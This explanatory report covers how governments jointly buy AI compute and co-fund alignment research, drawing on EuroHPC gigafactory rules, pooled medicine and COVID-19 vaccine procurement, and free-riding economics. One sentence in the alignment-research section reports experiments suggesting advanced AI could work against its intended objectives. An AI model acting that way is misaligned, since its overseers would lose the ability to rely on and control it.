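# Joint procurement and co-funding of AI compute and alignment research across national borders

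## What countries can buy and fund together

In joint procurement, two or more public authorities buy something through one tender, with one contract or a set of linked contracts. In co-funding, two or more funders pay for the same research programme or project, whether or not they pool their money. In artificial intelligence (AI), governments use joint procurement mainly to obtain computing capacity, and co-funding mainly to pay for research into keeping AI systems under human control. Both are difficult because one country's parliament may be approving money for a building, a company or a university in another.

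### Compute

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres, usually called accelerators, which carry out very large numbers of simple calculations at once. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to get answers. Because each generation of chips is faster than the last, a buyer can't judge capacity well from the number of chips alone. Analysts therefore often state capacity in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would supply it.

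Chips need other infrastructure and staff to be useful. A large training run spreads across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a thousand accelerators scattered over ten cities are much less useful for training than a thousand in one hall with a fast network between them. The hall needs cooling and a heavy electricity connection, as well as staff to keep the machine running and help researchers get their programs to work on it. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is the legal body through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers and computing time. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), it lists much the same parts for a complete facility: AI supercomputers, data centres, storage, fast networks, secure cloud access and support services.

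Servers and networking equipment usually wear out sooner than the data centres that house them. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent of the technical infrastructure investment of Alphabet, Google's parent company, went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, according to company figures quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The other 35 per cent went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to forty years. If a government's costs divide in a similar way, it will have to replace around two thirds of what it paid for within about six years, while the building can house several generations of chips.

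What a government should buy depends on what it already has. One with a data centre, a power supply and experienced staff may want only chips, and may join a neighbour's order to get a better price or earlier delivery. A government that wants to control who uses the machine and under what security rules has reason to buy a complete system, but it then needs a site, years of preparation and a running budget. The third option is to buy access time, which is the right to use an agreed amount of a facility's capacity over an agreed period. Access time suits a government whose needs are uncertain or temporary. The buyer avoids the cost of obsolete hardware, but it has less control during the contract and owns nothing afterwards.

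The EU's rules for its planned AI gigafactories, very large computing facilities that private consortia will build, allowed the EU and the participating states either to pay part of the cost of the computing equipment or to guarantee to buy access time of equivalent value. They chose access time, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Companies with far more money also rent facilities rather than pay the full cost of building them. Meta is putting up a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, Fitzgerald notes, and will then pay rent to use them.

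### Alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as intended and remain under human control. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, considers today's methods of training and controlling AI systems probably insufficient for future ones. It points to small-scale experiments that already showed signs that advanced AI could act unpredictably or work against its intended objectives. The institute wants contributions from fields as varied as cognitive science, learning theory and information theory, and the costs depend on the kind of work. A mathematician trying to prove that a training method is safe needs little beyond a salary. A team that tests how a model behaves needs to query it, often many thousands of times. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need its weights, the numbers it acquired in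 training, which the developers of the most advanced models mostly don't share. Researchers who train models to experiment on them need compute. A fund for alignment research may therefore have to provide compute and access to models as well as money, and a government that owns no frontier model can't provide the model access by itself.

### Joint procurement, co-funding and what they are not

Countries can buy through a joint tender while each contributes only to facilities in its own territory. The Brussels Times reported that eighteen EU member states have signed a joint procurement agreement with EuroHPC JU for the gigafactories. There is a single call for tenders, with common conditions and a common choice of winners. Under the EuroHPC regulation, as EuroHPC JU explains in its answers to bidders, each member state commits to finance its share of any gigafactory chosen within its own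 territory.

Co-funding can also move money in different ways. The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a fund that has backers from the British, Canadian and Australian governments as well as companies and charities. Funders in a scheme like this might pay into a single account, or each might pay the projects it prefers from a list they have all reviewed. They can also make in-kind contributions, which means giving equipment, staff or access time instead of cash.

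Several other arrangements look similar in a press release. In an exchange of access, two countries let each other's researchers use machines that each country bought alone. This can be very useful to the researchers, but there is no shared tender, often no money changes hands, and the two countries' total compute stays the same.

Common ownership often accompanies a joint purchase, but either can happen without the other. In the gigafactories' joint purchase, the public side acquires only access time. Countries can also share ownership of a facility without a joint tender, for instance when one builds it and later sells its neighbour a share.

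Development aid differs from joint purchasing in who is supposed to benefit. A donor that pays for a computing centre in a poorer country doesn't expect a share of the capacity for its own universities, whereas a partner in a joint purchase does. The two can overlap, because a rich partner may pay more than its share of a common machine so that a poorer country can join. Such an arrangement usually counts as a joint purchase if the larger payer gets something back beyond goodwill, and as aid otherwise.

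A political declaration with no money attached is the hardest arrangement to distinguish from a funded purchase. Ministers can promise to cooperate on AI safety or build shared infrastructure even if no legislature has passed an appropriation, which is its permission to spend a stated sum for a stated purpose in a stated period. States can also sign an agreement before the money has been appropriated. The eighteen states had signed theirs by the end of July 2026, but in November EuroHPC extended the deadline for one part of the tender to February 2027 so that all member states could finish their national budget procedures and submit their financial commitments (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Such a scheme is between a declaration and a funded purchase, and it gets closer to a funded purchase as each parliament votes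 its share.

### Four questions to ask of any scheme

Names are a poor guide to what an arrangement does, since a "partnership" may be a purchase contract and an "initiative" may have no budget. To compare nearly any scheme with others, it is enough to know who pays, who signs the contract, who owns the result, and who may use it.

Arvia, a hypothetical country, has cheap electricity and an empty data centre hall, while Belmark, another, has many AI researchers but nowhere to put a computer. They agree to jointly fund a computer with 10,000 accelerators, and expect to spend €600 million over six years on the building, equipment and running costs. Arvia will contribute 60 per cent (€360 million) and Belmark 40 per cent (€240 million).

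Each country's share of the cost depends on the value of the hall. Arvia counts the hall as €60 million of its €360 million contribution. If Belmark's auditors value it at €20 million, the total falls to €560 million, Belmark's share rises from 40 to about 43 per cent, and Belmark will want more computing time.

A country that signs the supply contract must pay the supplier even if its partner stops contributing. Suppose Arvia's research ministry signs with the supplier under Arvian law, and a separate agreement obliges Belmark to reimburse it every year. If Belmark's parliament refuses to approve the money in the third year, Arvia still owes the supplier. If both ministries had signed, the supplier would have a claim against each, but the ministries would first have had to agree on whose procurement law applied.

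Arvia could own the whole machine and give Belmark a contractual right to 40 per cent of its capacity. Or the two could own it 60 to 40, in which case neither could sell or replace it without the other's consent. Ten thousand accelerators running all year supply 87.6 million chip-hours before allowing for maintenance, so Belmark's share comes to about 35 million. Under either arrangement, the agreement has to state whether Belmark may give some of those hours to a private company or to a visiting scientist from a third country.

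The same two governments could instead buy access time from a private operator. Their payments and their researchers' hours could stay the same, but the operator would own the machine, each ministry could sign its own linked contract, and neither country would have hardware to keep or scrap after six years.

The same questions apply to research. The contract is a grant agreement, and the result is a set of papers, programs and data. Ownership often matters less than it does for a machine, because everyone can use a published finding, including countries that paid nothing. But if the project trains a model or finds a serious weakness in one, the funders may not want the result published, and who can use it then becomes as contentious as it is for hardware.

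### The sums involved

American technology companies are the largest buyers of AI compute, and their spending shapes the market in which governments buy. At the end of October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720–740 billion that year on capital expenditure, the cost of building and equipping facilities, according to Fitzgerald's total of the companies' guidance to investors. In January the total had been a little over $640 billion. Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same figures for Amazon and Microsoft. Most of this spending is related to AI, according to a New York Times report cited in International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

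The EU's gigafactory tender is the largest scheme through which several countries are buying compute together. It is backed by up to €10 billion of EU and national money, or $11.5 billion as converted in *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026). That sum, which will be spread over several years, is about 1.6 per cent of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

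Much of the €10 billion is also still only planned. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, which the participating states must at least match, but another €4 billion of EU money depends on a post-2027 budget that has not yet been adopted, according to Open Future. The first phase therefore relies on about €2 billion, or $2.3 billion at the same exchange rate. The four companies and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, or roughly $2.5 billion a day, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. EuroHPC's preceding programme, a network of 19 smaller "AI Factories" in 16 countries, is a €2.6 billion investment, according to EuroHPC JU's slides for an information session on the gigafactory tender.

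The comparison is rough. The companies rent out a good deal of their capacity, some of it to public bodies, so not all their spending is for their own models. The EU also expects its money to attract at least €20 billion of private investment, though the resulting €30 billion would still be less than 5 per cent of the four companies' plans for 2026. The companies could also scale back those plans. In a Bank of America survey of fund managers cited by PYMNTS, 52 per cent expected at least one of the big AI data centre operators to announce a cut within six months. Fitzgerald thinks the four are more likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Even if they halved their spending, the EU scheme at its full planned size would equal about 3 per cent of what they spent in a year.

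Governments also have to wait behind companies that have already placed large orders. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, according to its earnings remarks, quoted by Fitzgerald. A group of countries will not match these companies chip for chip at anything like the present level of public spending. Guaranteeing some capacity for universities, public bodies and small firms is a much more modest aim, and €10 billion can buy a lot of that capacity.

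Alignment research receives far less money than compute. The largest alignment fund backed by several governments is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute put at over £27 million in mid-2026. That is about $35 million (at about $1.30 to the pound), which the five companies spend on property and equipment in twenty minutes. The sum for the gigafactories, up to €10 billion, is about three hundred times as much. Not all of the £27 million is public money, because the fund's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and several charities and investors.

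The fund could still matter despite its relatively small size, because research money goes mainly on people, and the Alignment Project's usual maximum grant of £1 million can support a small team for a few years. The same sum would be negligible in the budget of a gigafactory, which the European Commission estimates needs an investment of at least €4–5 billion. But £27 million pays for only 27 grants of that size, and a project that has to train its own large models could spend its whole grant on compute before hiring anyone.

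## Whether pooling money helps: scale, bargaining power and free-riding

A government that pools its money gives up some control over it, so it needs a reason to think the pool will achieve more than spending alone would. Supporters usually offer one of three arguments: some facilities cost more than one country will pay, a large buyer may get lower prices or earlier delivery, or openly published research tends to be underfunded when each country pays only for what benefits itself. The strength of the evidence varies a good deal between these arguments, and a scheme that does well on one can do badly on another.

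### Scale

The argument from scale assumes that a facility is much less useful below a certain size, and that a facility of that size costs more than one government will spend. Particle physics fits both assumptions, which is why European states built CERN together. AI compute fits the first for large training runs, because five countries with 2,000 accelerators each can't do what one country could do with 10,000 in one hall. Whether the second holds depends on the country. A gigafactory would use up the research budget of a small European state, but a large state could pay for one if it cut enough other spending.

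Sharing also spreads the fixed costs. As an invented example, suppose a hall, a power connection and a core staff cost €120 million regardless of the number of accelerators, and each accelerator adds €40,000. A country that buys 2,000 accelerators alone pays €200 million, or €100,000 per accelerator. Five countries that buy 10,000 together pay €520 million, or €104 million per country and €52,000 per accelerator.

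Critics reply that countries can rent capacity from cloud companies instead of building it, in small amounts and for as long as they need it. If an operator charged the equivalent of €60,000 per accelerator over the same period, each country could rent its 2,000 for €120 million. The joint machine would then save each country €16 million instead of €96 million, and that may not be worth several years of talks with four other governments.

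Renting works less well for very large blocks of connected chips. The operator needs thousands of chips free in one place for months, and companies book such blocks well in advance. Renting also exposes a government to the operator's prices and terms when the contract ends. But countries can pool money for rent as easily as for purchases, so even if they need a large facility, they don't necessarily need to own it.

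The scale argument is even weaker for alignment research, since much of the work needs few chips. But pooling does bring economies of scale in reviewing proposals. A small country may have only a handful of people who can assess a project on the internal workings of AI models, and most of them will know the applicants or be applicants themselves. A joint fund can find reviewers in all its member countries.

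### Bargaining power

A buyer can get a better deal only if the seller has something to concede, such as part of its profit or earlier delivery. The buyer must also have an alternative to that seller, and if the buyer is a pool, its members must stay in it. Governments have bought compute jointly too few times to provide much evidence about the effect on price, but they have pooled their orders for medicines for decades.

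Economic theory doesn't settle whether buying as a group lowers the price. In older models, where a single supplier bargains with each of its customers, a group gets a lower price if each extra unit costs the supplier more to make than the last, and a higher price if each extra unit costs less. This is because a small buyer in effect bargains over the last units produced. If those cost the most to make, its order contains little profit to share, and joining a group lets it bargain over the cheaper units too.

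Dubois, Lefouili and Straub (2020), in *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries*, assume instead that hospitals and pharmacies accept whatever price they are offered, and that bargaining begins only when a central agency buys for them. They prove that, under this assumption, central purchasing lowers prices whether the supplier's unit costs rise or fall with output. But a research ministry that puts a supercomputer out to tender is already bargaining, so the older models, whose results are less certain, may describe it better.

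Dubois and his two co-authors tested their prediction on 40 essential medicines in the Philippines, Serbia, Tunisia, Zambia, Senegal, the Indian state of Kerala and three South African provinces. In several of these places, public bodies bought some medicines centrally and others separately, while private buyers purchased many of the same ones, so the economists could compare prices for the same medicine in the same country and year. Medicines that the public sector bought centrally cost 40 to 44 per cent less. The gap narrowed to about 33 per cent when they compared only identical products. Governments may also centralise the purchases on which savings are easiest, and when the economists corrected for that, the gap was 15 per cent. Even that figure doesn't prove that central buying lowers prices, because the data covered too few years to show what happened to a medicine's price when a country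 switched systems. The economists also couldn't separate the effect of bargaining power from ordinary discounts for large orders.

The saving was smaller where suppliers were few. The study measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, which is 100 per cent for a monopoly, 50 per cent for two equal firms and 10 per cent for ten equal firms. The saving disappeared at an index of 46 per cent with the correction for governments' choices and 87 per cent without it. These estimates are too far apart for either to be a precise threshold. Any market where one firm has at least 68 per cent of sales exceeds the lower figure, and the market for AI accelerators, which Nvidia dominates, probably does.

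All of that pooling took place inside countries. Wang and Zahur (2024), in *Procurement Institutions and Essential Drug Supply in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, studied pooling across borders and found something close to the opposite. They compared the prices that 106 countries paid between 2007 and 2017 when buying a drug directly from the manufacturer and when buying it through an international pool. Prices were 30 per cent lower through the pool run by the Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and 23 per cent lower through United Nations agencies. The Global Fund's pool saved 37 per cent on drugs with more concentrated supply and 20 per cent on the rest. Countries that bought small quantities saved about twice as much as those that bought large ones.

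Wang and Zahur's explanation is that a very large buyer can bargain even with a supplier that controls much of the market, whereas a single country can't. If they are right, the two studies are consistent, and a pool's bargaining power depends on its size relative to the supplier's other customers. The Global Fund finances about 40 per cent of what low- and middle-income countries spend on HIV drugs. The EU's gigafactory scheme is very small compared with what the big American technology companies spend, and a chip supplier that lost the EU's order could probably sell the same chips to one of them.

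A bigger order does little by itself to lower the price. In *Affordability of adult HIV/AIDS treatment in developing countries*, a 1 per cent increase in the quantity of HIV drugs was associated with a price reduction of about 0.05 per cent, so doubling an order would cut the price by only 3 or 4 per cent. The paper also supports the view that a sole buyer can offset a monopolist's power only when alternative suppliers exist.

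A sole supplier may not even reply to a pooled buyer. India's National Cancer Grid, a network of cancer centres, pooled its purchases in 2019 and 2020. It had to drop the leukaemia drug dasatinib because the only supplier never sent a quote (*A National Cancer Grid pooled procurement initiative, India*). It also withdrew cetuximab, another drug with a single vendor.

These failures are a minority. *A systematic review of pooled procurement of medicines and vaccines* covers 29 empirical studies of prices or costs, most of which found that prices fell. One reported that the price of hepatitis C medicines in Colombia fell by 90 per cent after the country began buying through an international pool, though changes in law and better planning also contributed. Most medicines in the large studies were old enough for several firms to make them. The newest accelerators are more like drugs first approved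 from 1997 onwards, on which the Global Fund's pool saved 15 per cent, compared with 36 per cent on drugs from before 1990.

### Getting served first

In a shortage, a buyer's place in the queue can matter more than the price. In June 2020 the European Commission began buying COVID-19 vaccines for all 27 member states. By November 2021 it had signed eleven contracts with eight manufacturers, for up to 4.6 billion doses at an expected cost of about €71 billion, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022).

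The EU's large vaccine order brought no obvious discount. The EU paid about €15 a dose on average. The UK, buying alone, paid about £10, or roughly €12, and the United States committed $28.2 billion for 1.7 billion doses, or about €14 each. The three bought different mixes of vaccines on different terms, so we can't conclude from these prices that pooling raised costs, but there is also no sign that it lowered them much.

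The joint order did not get the EU its vaccines first, either. The Commission signed eight of its contracts before regulators had cleared the vaccines, and none of the eight explicitly gave the EU priority if world demand exceeded supply. The UK had priority clauses in four of its five advance contracts, and American law lets the government put its own orders ahead of a manufacturer's other customers. In the first quarter of 2021 AstraZeneca delivered 30 million doses to the EU instead of 120 million. The contract had no explicit remedy for this, so the Commission sued. In June a Brussels court found that the company had given the UK priority by not using two of its plants for the EU, and that this was an intentional breach of the contract. The court ordered it to deliver 50 million doses by late September or pay €10 for each missing dose.

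The EU had caught up by the end of 2021, when its members had received almost 952 million doses and fully vaccinated 80 per cent of adults. Two of that year's contracts included priority clauses with penalties. The auditors mostly criticised timing, contract terms and a lack of early analysis of how manufacturers would produce the doses, which are mistakes a single government could also have made.

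The smaller member states probably gained most from the EU's joint purchase of COVID-19 vaccines. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands had already formed a buying group, and AstraZeneca had announced a deal with them for up to 400 million doses before the Commission took over negotiations for all member states. If the four had continued alone, Estonia or Malta might have waited behind them.

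COVAX tried to pool COVID-19 vaccine orders for the whole world. The World Health Organization, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the research funder CEPI launched it in April 2020, and 193 countries and territories eventually took part. Richer participants would pay for their own doses, while donors would pay for 92 poorer countries. Chatham House notes that COVAX could work as its founders intended only if essentially every government bought through it instead of making its own deals.

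The rich countries made their own deals anyway. The US and the UK placed the first orders in May 2020, and by the end of that summer the UK, EU countries and Canada had bought enough doses to cover more than their populations, according to Launch and Scale Speedometer's *Vaccine Purchases*. The Center for Policy Impact (2020) concluded that August that nobody could stop such deals, and that the best hope was to arrange them so that COVAX benefited too. A year after the first orders, COVAX had supplied less than 4 per cent of the 2.1 billion doses given worldwide, according to Axios' *The global vaccine failure* (2021). By the end of 2021, COVAX had delivered just under 1 billion doses, against a target of 2 billion.

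Accounts differ on why COVAX fell short. *The Failure of COVAX* (2024) blames rich countries for committing too little money. In *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study*, an independent review for Gavi, Cooper, Jain and colleagues (2023) agree that COVAX had too little cash at first to sign big orders, but consider it unclear whether this strongly affected the timing of its deals. They put more weight on the market power of rich buyers and on export restrictions, above all India's, which cut COVAX off from its most important supplier for poorer countries. A critic quoted in Health Policy Watch's *COVAX Shortcomings Under Microscope Ahead Of Gavi Vaccine Alliance Board Meeting* said the companies had behaved as expected, selling first to those who could pay most. Earlier money would probably have moved COVAX up the queue, but it would not have lifted India's export restrictions.

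Cooper and colleagues found that COVAX got the lowest prices on the market for low-income and lower-middle-income countries, and it supplied 79 per cent of the vaccines that participating low-income countries received in 2021. It had distributed nearly two billion doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025). But its deliveries were late, which may be connected to the low prices, because a manufacturer that is short of doses has little reason to serve its lowest-paying customers first.

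A group of governments buying compute is in some ways in a weaker position than COVAX was. It competes with companies that have more money and order years ahead, and it will probably get no discount from a dominant chip supplier that can sell everything it makes. But chips are only part of the cost of compute. The group can bargain with the firms that assemble servers and build or operate data centres, because they face more competition than the chip designer does. The group could also pay once to adapt its members' research software to another maker's chips, which would make a threat to switch more believable.

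The vaccine cases suggest that buyers do better on delivery when they commit money early and write priority and penalties into the contract. They also suggest that a pool needs a rule on members' private deals, since the largest members have the best chance of striking one and their deals hurt the pool most. A contract offers much less protection when the exporting country's government stops shipments, as India's did in 2021 with vaccines from a manufacturer COVAX depended on.

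### Free-riding on published research

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can stop non-payers from using it. A published method for detecting deception in AI models is close to a pure public good, because a laboratory in a country that paid nothing can read the paper and apply the method.

Suppose an alignment project costs 100 and is worth 30 to each of five countries. The total benefit of 150 exceeds the cost, but no country will pay 100 alone for a benefit of 30. If all five share the cost equally, each pays 20 and gains 10. If one withdraws, the other four each pay 25 and still gain 5, while the fifth pays nothing and gains 30. If two withdraw, the project fails, because the remaining three would each have to pay 33.3 for a benefit of 30.

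| Countries paying | Each pays | Net gain of each payer | Gain of each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10 | none left out |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| 3 | 33.3 | loss of 3.3, so the project fails | 0 |

If all five countries are paying, each would do better by leaving as long as the other four stay. Once only four are paying, any country that left would end the project and lose its own gain of 5. The likely result is therefore four payers and one free-rider, but the numbers don't determine which country that will be. Each has a reason to announce early that its budget is exhausted, and if two do so at once, the project fails and all five get nothing.

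The countries could agree that the scheme lapses if anyone leaves, so that each would gain 10 by staying and nothing by leaving. But if one left, the other four would still gain 5 each by carrying on, so they would have good reason to waive the clause, and the fifth country knows this. A condition on matched funding from an outside body is harder to waive, because the four can't release the money themselves.

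The five countries in the example are identical, but real countries differ. One that is home to several AI developers, or that worries more than its neighbours about losing control of AI, might value the project at 120 and pay for it alone. The others would free-ride, but the work would be done, and a joint fund would do little more than share the cost more fairly.

Payers also get benefits that don't come with the published paper, such as a say in what researchers study, early access to the results and trained people who stay in the country. If these are worth 10 to each payer, three countries are enough to keep the project going, since each pays 33.3 and gets 40 in benefits. A country in a group of five would still be tempted to leave unless these private benefits were worth more to it than its share of the cost, which is 20.

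Most research spending is also easier to divide than the project in the example. If a country leaves a £27 million fund, the fund continues but makes fewer grants. Free-riding then leaves the fund permanently too small, which is much less noticeable than a project collapsing. A joint fund also adds nothing to total spending on alignment research if each member pays its share by cutting its own national programme by the same amount.

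Compute is different because the owners can exclude countries that don't pay, and when one team uses an hour on a chip, no other team can use that hour. Suppose the 100 buys a computer whose capacity is worth 150, or 30 for each of the five countries. A country that withdraws loses its 30. The remaining four pay 25 each and get capacity worth 37.5 each. If they have a use for the extra hours, each gains 12.5, more than the 10 it gained before, so one country's refusal to pay isn't a reason for the others to give up.

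Sellers could withhold vaccine doses from non-payers too, but COVAX still struggled. Its rich members paid for doses, but through their own contracts and for themselves first. The greater risk to a joint compute scheme is therefore that members will buy their own machines and lose interest, rather than that outsiders will use the shared one without paying. Outsiders can free-ride only on the research produced on the machine, if researchers publish it.

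### The costs of pooling

Pooled orders usually take longer. The EU set up the body that oversaw its vaccine purchases on 18 June 2020, two months after the UK launched its vaccine taskforce. Wang and Zahur found that buying through the Global Fund's pool added 105 days to the time between order and delivery, which averaged 132 days for direct purchases. Orders have to come in early so that the pool can reach the quantities at which prices fall. However, the share of orders that arrived later than scheduled was 26 percentage points lower. Slow but dependable delivery suits a ministry that knows what it will need next year. Delay has another drawback for chips, because better ones keep coming. If a government replaces its servers because newer chips are available, and not because the old ones wear out, a 105-day delay takes up about 5 per cent of a six-year working life, which a 15 per cent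 discount would easily cover. A delay of a year or more would cancel such a discount, and joint tenders can slip by months while they wait for national budgets, as the gigafactory tender already has.

Negotiation takes more work as the number of partners grows. Two partners have one relationship to manage, five have ten, and the EU's 27 members would have 351 if each dealt separately with every other. Joint bodies are meant to avoid this. For vaccines, the member states appointed a steering board with one representative each, and negotiators from seven countries bargained alongside Commission officials. On a larger scale, even joint bodies become burdensome. Cooper and colleagues concluded that COVAX's new committees added a good deal of administrative work without fully giving participants the involvement they wanted. Intermediaries also charge fees. Agents for the Global Fund's pool take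 1.5 to 5 per cent of the order and UNICEF takes 3 to 8 per cent, which would use up a noticeable part of a 15 per cent saving.

With a single fund, one mistake can also affect every country at once. If five national review panels judge independently and each has a 20 per cent chance of supporting an unfashionable approach to alignment, the chance that at least one funds it is 67 per cent. If they merge into one panel that is no more adventurous, the chance falls to 20 per cent. In practice the gap is smaller, because national panels read the same journals and often ask the same people for advice. A joint fund can also deliberately back several approaches, as the EU did when it supported eight vaccine candidates based on four technologies. But the EU's later orders went mostly to Pfizer and BioNTech, which the Commission considered reliable suppliers. Though each such choice is sensible,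 over the years they leave a fund supporting very few approaches. Separate budgets waste some money on duplicated work, but some of that duplication is useful when nobody knows which methods will succeed.

Some also worry that joint spending meant to make AI safer will make it more powerful sooner. The same machines can train models for safety experiments or for sale. Safety research can also speed up AI development. Alignment researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people rate highly, and it became a standard step in making commercial chatbots. Defenders of public schemes can reply that the schemes spend too little to change the pace of an industry that invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year. That is a fair reply for compute but less convincing for research, because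 an idea that took little money to develop can spread to every developer within months.

Pooling makes this risk harder to manage if the members want different things. One government may join a shared facility to support safety research and another to help its own AI companies, and they will disagree about who should get access time. A fund that pays only for alignment research can at least reject a proposal whose main effect would be a more capable model. The operator of a shared computer would have to check what users run on it, and members that joined to help their companies may not want close checks.

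## Sharing and jointly owning supercomputers

Before European governments set out to buy AI capacity together, they had two ways to share supercomputers, which scientists use to forecast the weather or simulate new materials. They could exchange time on machines that each had bought alone, or own a machine jointly. Exchange is easier to arrange, but it lasts only as long as the machine's owner wants it to.

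### Exchange through PRACE

Several European countries set up the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe (PRACE) as a non-profit association in May 2010, according to *Partnering for pan-European supercomputing*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. France, Germany, Italy and Spain, known as the hosting members, paid for and ran the largest machines. Researchers elsewhere in Europe could apply for time on them, and PRACE selected applications by peer review.

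The four hosts provided resources worth up to €400 million between 2010 and 2015, according to PRACE. Switzerland opened a machine to PRACE's applicants in 2016, which brought the total to seven machines in five countries. All 26 members paid an annual fee, and many also offered time on their national machines as an in-kind contribution. The original four hosts supplied over 11 billion core hours, according to CORDIS. A core hour is one hour's use of one processor core, so this is about what 250,000 cores would supply by running continuously for five years.

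An exchange like this strains relations between members that host machines and members that don't. Suppose the hosts offer 100 million hours and peer review awards 35 million of them to researchers from other countries. The hosts' taxpayers have then paid for 35 million hours that their own researchers can't use, and a finance ministry may ask why. The hosts do benefit, because their researchers can use one another's machines, which differ in design, and the machines bring skilled jobs. The other members' complaint is that they don't choose the machines and can't stop a host from withdrawing one.

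The hosts had pledged their resources for only five years, so PRACE needed a new agreement after that. According to CORDIS, it was still moving to its second phase when a later EU support project began. However, *PRACE Change of Pace*, an article from the Swedish supercomputing centre PDC, praises how quickly PRACE opened a fast track for COVID-19 research. The machines already existed, so PRACE only had to change which projects got access first.

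### Agreements between two countries

Two governments can arrange an exchange without an association. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and its Canadian counterpart, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), published a memorandum on compute in January 2024. In DSIT's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024), the two ministries agree to explore access to computing capacity, ways to reduce its environmental impact, joint research projects and the training of AI specialists. The memorandum is not legally binding, creates no financial obligations, and leaves the resources and timetable to later talks.

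The results so far are mostly meetings and further agreements. A Canadian delegation toured British supercomputing sites in July 2024. In November 2025, 21 months after the first memorandum, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, EPCC, signed another memorandum with the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which supports the country's research computing. The two organisations planned to share knowledge in 2026 about giving researchers and companies access, scheduling jobs, protecting data and running data centres sustainably, according to EPCC (2025). Their staff may also sit on each other's review committees. This could help both countries run their machines better, but EPCC's announcement includes no exchange of computing time.

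Canada and the UK made a more specific promise for AI safety research. In ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, ministers announced that the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) would share its priority access to the UK's AI Research Resource with its Canadian counterpart for their joint research. The resource is a group of publicly funded AI supercomputers. The promise was probably easier to make because the British institute already had the computing time and needed no new appropriation. But every hour it shares comes out of its own allocation, so it has a reason to share less when it is busy.

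### How EuroHPC buys a supercomputer

EuroHPC JU's rules for joint ownership come from Regulation 2021/1173, which the Council of the European Union amended in 2024 and 2026. The regulation is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

To buy a supercomputer, EuroHPC first invites data centres in EU member states to apply to host it, each backed by its own state or by a group of states called a hosting consortium. EuroHPC's Governing Board, which represents the EU and the participating states, then compares the full cost of owning and running the machine at each site, the centre's experience, its buildings and networks, and the service it can offer users. Applicants must also prove that their governments will cover whatever the EU doesn't pay, until EuroHPC transfers, sells or scraps the machine. Under the 2021 text, a state that already hosts a high-end or mid-range machine must wait at least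 five years after its selection before competing for a new one. This gives other countries a chance, though it may sometimes exclude the most experienced centre.

EuroHPC and the chosen host must sign a hosting agreement before the tender starts. It covers acceptance tests, liability, quality of service, the host country's share of the costs and what happens to the machine at the end of its life. EU law governs the agreement. The host country's law fills any gaps, and the EU's Court of Justice settles disputes. Partners therefore don't have to renegotiate these points for each machine.

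EuroHPC then runs the tender for the largest machines, while for mid-range ones the host may run it on behalf of both. The specifications have to reflect what users need, and EuroHPC must consider whether a supplier can keep providing parts throughout the machine's life. The Governing Board may also, for security reasons, restrict who can bid. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) reports that EuroHPC has given weight to what a bid would add to the European economy and its supply chains, and that the EU's General Court upheld this approach in 2022 in a case Lenovo brought. But such a preference mostly affects which firm assembles the machine. The evaluation describes Europe as totally dependent on the United States for high-end processors.

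The supplier then installs the machine and EuroHPC tests it, after which the host runs it. How much the EU pays and who owns the machine depend on its type:

| Type of machine | EU pays at most, of purchase cost | EU pays at most, of running cost | Owner | Earliest transfer to the host or private partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end | 50% | 50% | EuroHPC | 5 years after acceptance |
| AI-optimised | 50% | 50% | EuroHPC | 5 years after acceptance |
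| Quantum | 50% | 50% | EuroHPC | 4 years after acceptance |
| Mid-range | 35% | 35% | EuroHPC and the host country's authorities | when fully depreciated |
| Industrial-grade | 35% | nothing | EuroHPC, alone or with companies | 4 years after acceptance |

A high-end machine performs at least 10¹⁸ operations a second (exascale), and a mid-range one runs at no less than a tenth of that speed. The row for AI-optimised machines comes from the 2024 amendment, summarised in the European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

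Under these rules, EuroHPC owns the whole of a high-end machine even though the EU pays no more than half of its cost. The EU's access time is proportional to what it paid, up to 50 per cent of the hours on a high-end machine and 35 per cent on a mid-range one. The host state gets the rest. In a consortium, the states decide among themselves how to divide it. If the host later takes over a high-end machine, it pays EuroHPC the machine's remaining value. If the machine is scrapped instead, EuroHPC and the host split the cost of scrapping it equally.

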